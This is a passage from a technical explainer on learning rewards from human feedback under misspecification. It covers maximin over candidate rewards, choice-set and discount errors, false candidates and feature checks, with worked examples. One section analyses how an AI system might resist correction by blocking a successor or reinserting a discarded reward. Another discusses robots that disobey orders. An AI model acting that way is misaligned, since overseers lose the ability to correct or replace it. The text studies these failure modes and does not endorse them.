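In the earlier example, the owner took the shortcut, and the lawn's weight could be anything from −1 to 1. A robot that assumes a perfect demonstrator concludes that the weight is at least −0.83, because the owner passed up the familiar route. Suppose the weight is really −1. The owner may have been in a hurry and made a choice 10 worse than the best, in which case the tolerance ε should have been 10 instead of 0. Or roadworks may have closed the familiar route that day, in which case the choice is only evidence that the owner preferred the shortcut to staying at home, which is true for every weight in the range. In both cases the robot computes a worst case of 50 for the shortcut, which is really worth 40.

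*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors about which options the person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

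They simulated such errors on small grids with lava. This table gives the average loss compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

| Options the robot assumed | Best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

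Most errors did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every row, but the last row included a loss of 24.7. In that case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. If every other path on the robot's list was better than that one, the robot inferred that the person wanted long journeys and a lot of lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that the person had many options. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) supports assuming fewer. It proves that in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. This doesn't contradict Freedman and colleagues' simulations, which measured average losses for a robot that maximised average reward. For maximin with near-optimal demonstrations, underestimating is safer, because each option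 that the robot thinks the person rejected adds a constraint on the reward. A shorter list therefore leaves a larger candidate set, which contains the true reward if the person really had every option on the list and ε is large enough.

The person's purpose matters too. Someone may demonstrate a task just to get it done, or may exaggerate to help the learner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports Milli and Dragan's result that mistaking an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher always does more harm than the reverse mistake.

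These mistakes can be hard to notice because there is often a false reward that fits the behaviour well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for such a reward on a simulated course with ice patches, cones and parked cars. It gives an ordinary method the true reward, then lets it fit inattentive people's behaviour by adding a bonus for visiting ice, so a person who overlooked the ice could appear to like it.

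### Why more data can make things worse

More data make the candidate set smaller while keeping the true reward inside, provided the feedback model is right. A wrong model can make the set shrink around a false reward.

Suppose response B, the baseline, is better than response A by 0.5, but raters choose A 60% of the time because it has a confident tone. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, so the true d is −0.5. A designer who trusts the Bradley–Terry model keeps every candidate reward function whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum.

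| Comparisons | Values of d in the set | Worst-case gain from switching to A | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.87 to 1.80 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.82 | Just above 0 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.54 | 0.28 | −0.5 |

With ten comparisons, the candidate set is wide enough to contain the true reward, and maximin correctly keeps B. With a hundred, it switches to A, which loses 0.5 under the true reward. With a thousand, the worst-case gain from switching, calculated over the candidate set, is 0.28, but the actual loss is still 0.5.

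Each comparison puts the true reward about 0.1 further behind the best-fitting one in log-likelihood. The gap is about 1 after ten comparisons and 10 after a hundred, so the true reward eventually falls out of the set if the slack is fixed or grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the general point that confidence bounds for a misspecified reward model must include an approximation error, which may not vanish as preference data accumulate.

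Merker and colleagues saw a mild version of this with real people. Twelve participants guided a robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The robot already had a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop, and each participant added three more. When the robot gave no guidance, the extra demonstrations slightly lowered the learned reward's score, by 0.018 on a normalised scale. When participants were shown what the robot had learned so far, the score still fell by 0.016.

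### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong a feedback model can be before it misleads the learner. The learner assumes that people act according to one model when they follow another, and finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The error is the distance between the learned and true rewards, based on how they rank policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and at 0.5 the two rewards are already nearly unrelated.

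Misjudging how noisy people's choices are is a common error, but it is harmless by this measure because the learner gets only the scale of the reward wrong, not the ranking. Maximin's choice also stays the same if all the candidates change scale by the same factor, though the guaranteed value changes. If people are twice as erratic as the learner assumes, a guaranteed gain of 50 is really 100, and so is a loss of 50. If the candidates come from groups with different noise levels, their scales change by different factors, which can change the choice.

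An error in the discount factor is far more dangerous, however small. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner can't detect potential shaping of the form 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but at a discount factor of 0.98 the added terms no longer cancel. Over a whole run they add −Φ(s₀) and

0.01 × [ Φ(s₁) + 0.98 Φ(s₂) + 0.98² Φ(s₃) + … ]

If Φ is 10,000 in one state, the learned reward includes a false bonus of 100, before discounting, for each visit to that state after the start. The behaviour places no limit on Φ. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any feedback model that is unaffected by shaping, any discount error can produce a learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

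The same holds for errors about how the environment works. In the earlier example of an action that leads to X or Y with equal probability and earns 5 on average, one candidate could assign rewards of 1,005 to X and −995 to Y. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the action's average reward under that candidate is 25 instead of 5.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and a person who prefers B by the same amount chooses A 49.75% of the time. Their rewards rank the options in opposite orders, but their behaviour is almost identical. Skalse and Abate prove that every feedback model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Holding the size of the reward fixed doesn't remove this weakness, because most of that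 size can come from shaping terms that don't affect behaviour.

The theorems show what can happen, but not how often. They also allow a very wide range of rewards. Limiting the size of each reward would limit Φ in the discount example, and therefore the false bonus. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set might avoid some of the negative results, but only if it contains the true reward.

Their earlier paper, from 2023, used a coarser test, which only classed two rewards as equivalent or not. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the assumption that people act optimally tolerated no errors, while the assumption that they are more likely to choose better actions tolerated a fairly wide range. For example, a learner that makes the second assumption can still find the best policy when the person usually takes the best action and otherwise acts at random.

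A better feedback model would help, but Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that anyone can remove all the errors. Doing so would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

### A false candidate

The opposite mistake is to keep a reward that should not be in the set. Suppose r1 and r2 are both reasonable, but a faulty source adds a third candidate under which every delivery does slight harm:

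| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Value under the false candidate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 50 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 40 | −5 | −5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin robot now stays put. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of making a delivery has a negative value under the false candidate. The mistake would barely affect a robot that averaged over the candidates. If the false candidate had a probability of 1% and the other two shared the rest equally, the shortcut would still be worth about 69 on average.

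A false candidate can't break the guarantee, but here it has made the guarantee useless. The robot is still worth at least 0 under the true reward, but no parcels arrive, and the owner will notice that. The mistake can be harder to notice when the true reward is missing from the candidate set, because the robot may look busy and report a high worst-case value.

A different baseline can neutralise this particular false candidate. If the familiar route is the baseline, the robot keeps to it as before, because both alternatives do worse under r2. But with this baseline, the robot would also stay on that route if the neighbour were asleep and the designer had forgotten her.

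A false candidate may also give an AI system a reason to resist correction. A reader raised this objection to Jessica Taylor's proposal, which gives every candidate a value of 0 if the system shuts down. Suppose the system expects people to notice that one candidate is wrong and build a successor without it. The successor would neglect the false candidate, so the first system might try to stop people from building the successor, or try to put the false candidate back in. Taylor replied that the zero point already includes whatever people would do after a shutdown, including building the successor. The first system therefore can't make things worse for the successor's values than a shutdown would, unless those values are missing from its own set.

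For example, suppose blocking the successor is worth 20 under the false candidate and −30 under the true reward. If both are in the set, blocking has a worst case of at most −30, and shutting down is better. If the true reward is missing and blocking does no harm under the remaining candidates, the system has no reason to avoid it. Taylor's reply works when the set contains a false candidate, but not when it also lacks the true reward, and a set that people want to replace may have both faults. The reply also does not rule out interference if the system can make up the loss to the true reward in some other way.

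### Enlarging the set

The obvious protection against a missing reward is a larger set. This works well if the designer has some idea what the alternatives are. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She asks for the shortest flight, but her past purchases suggest that she prefers cheap ones. One source implies that an hour is nine times as bad as a dollar, and the other implies the reverse. At least one of them is misleading. Maximin can keep both:

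| Flight | Value if time matters more | Value if money matters more | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −82 |

It books the $2 flight, and the guarantee of −47 holds if either source is right.

Both sources may be partly wrong, though, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a wider set of reward functions, in which each feature's weight can come from either source independently. They tested several ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen, using an agent that maximised average reward but avoided actions that would stop it from pursuing other possible rewards later.

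In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. If one of the sources is right, the agent should turn its flour into dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. If both strong preferences may be mistakes, pasta could be what the person wants, and the agent should leave the flour alone, as it did with the wider set. An even wider set allowed normally distributed errors in every weight. It was meant to include the true reward, but it also included false ones under which cake was bad, so the agent made no cake even in a test where both sources favoured it.

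Suppose a designer using maximin adds every reward function that differs from some candidate by at most δ for each state and action. The opponent, which picks the worst reward function for each policy, can then subtract δ everywhere, so each policy's normalised worst case falls by exactly δ. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so maximin chooses the same policy as before but guarantees a lower value.

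With a baseline, the ranking can change. The baseline's gain over itself is always 0, but the worst-case gain of a policy that never does the same thing as the baseline falls by 2δ. If staying put is the baseline and δ is in the same units as the routes' values, the familiar route's worst-case gain is 50 − 2δ and the shortcut's is 40 − 2δ, so the robot stops delivering once δ exceeds 25. In the example with the neighbour, the true reward is 250 away from the nearest candidate, so δ would have to be at least 250 for the set to contain it, ten times the value above which deliveries stop.

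Adding features does less harm to agents that follow an estimate of the reward than to maximin agents. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that learns a person's reward from their orders and disobeys when its estimate favours a different action. The robot still did better than one that always obeyed when its model included irrelevant features, because it eventually learned that they had no weight, but it could do worse when relevant features were missing. They conclude that designers should err towards too many features. This advice is riskier for maximin, because the opponent can give an extra feature's weight the worst value in the allowed range until the data limit it.

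### Checking for conflict

An agent can watch for signs that no candidate fits, instead of enlarging the set in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so an ordinary learner would treat each push as evidence about the features it does have and change the wrong weights.

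A robot can estimate both the reward and a number β, which measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. It assumes the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so β is 0 for a person who acts at random and large for one who nearly always chooses well. If β is low for every candidate, either the person is acting carelessly or the set is missing something, and the robot learns less from the input. An earlier version of this method, described in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), significantly reduced unintended learning when people corrected something outside the robot's model, and did no harm when they corrected a feature it knew.

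In the delivery example, suppose the owner orders the robot to stay at home. This is the worst option under both r1 and r2, so the best explanation under either is that the owner chose at random among the three options. That gives β = 0 and reveals the conflict. But suppose the owner tells the robot to take the shortcut to avoid waking the neighbour. Because r1 explains this order perfectly, the robot concludes that the owner doesn't mind about the lawn, and the check detects no conflict.

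Bobu and colleagues recognise that enlarging the set weakens the check, because a larger set is more likely to contain a reward that explains a given correction. Only more, and more varied, feedback can then reveal that no candidate explains all of it. They tested the method on motion-planning tasks with few features.

### Asking and deferring

More feedback helps only if it addresses what the candidate set is missing. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. A language model first removes features unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account.

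In their study with twelve people, this raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021, whereas the demonstrations without such an explanation had lowered it. Some of the advantage may come from the learning method, which gave more weight to the named feature only when the robot had asked about it. The robot also always named the right feature, so the result shows that people can answer a good question but doesn't show that the robot will find one. The method also assumes a complete list of features. A robot that knows only about the lawn might never learn about the neighbour, however often it asks about the lawn.

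A robot can defer to a person without knowing what its model is missing. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it return to a safe baseline whenever a person makes a choice its model treats as impossible. Milli and colleagues give a test for missing features, designed for a robot that uses the best-fitting reward. The reward that best fits a single order should nearly always make that order the best option, because some reward usually does. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how often this happens. If the count is too low, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

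The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design offers similar protection, but their proof also needs the true world to be on the agent's list.

A fallback also has to be good under the reward that the designer missed. If the delivery robot notices a conflict and returns to the familiar route, it wakes the neighbour. Staying put would let her sleep, but the robot would deliver nothing.
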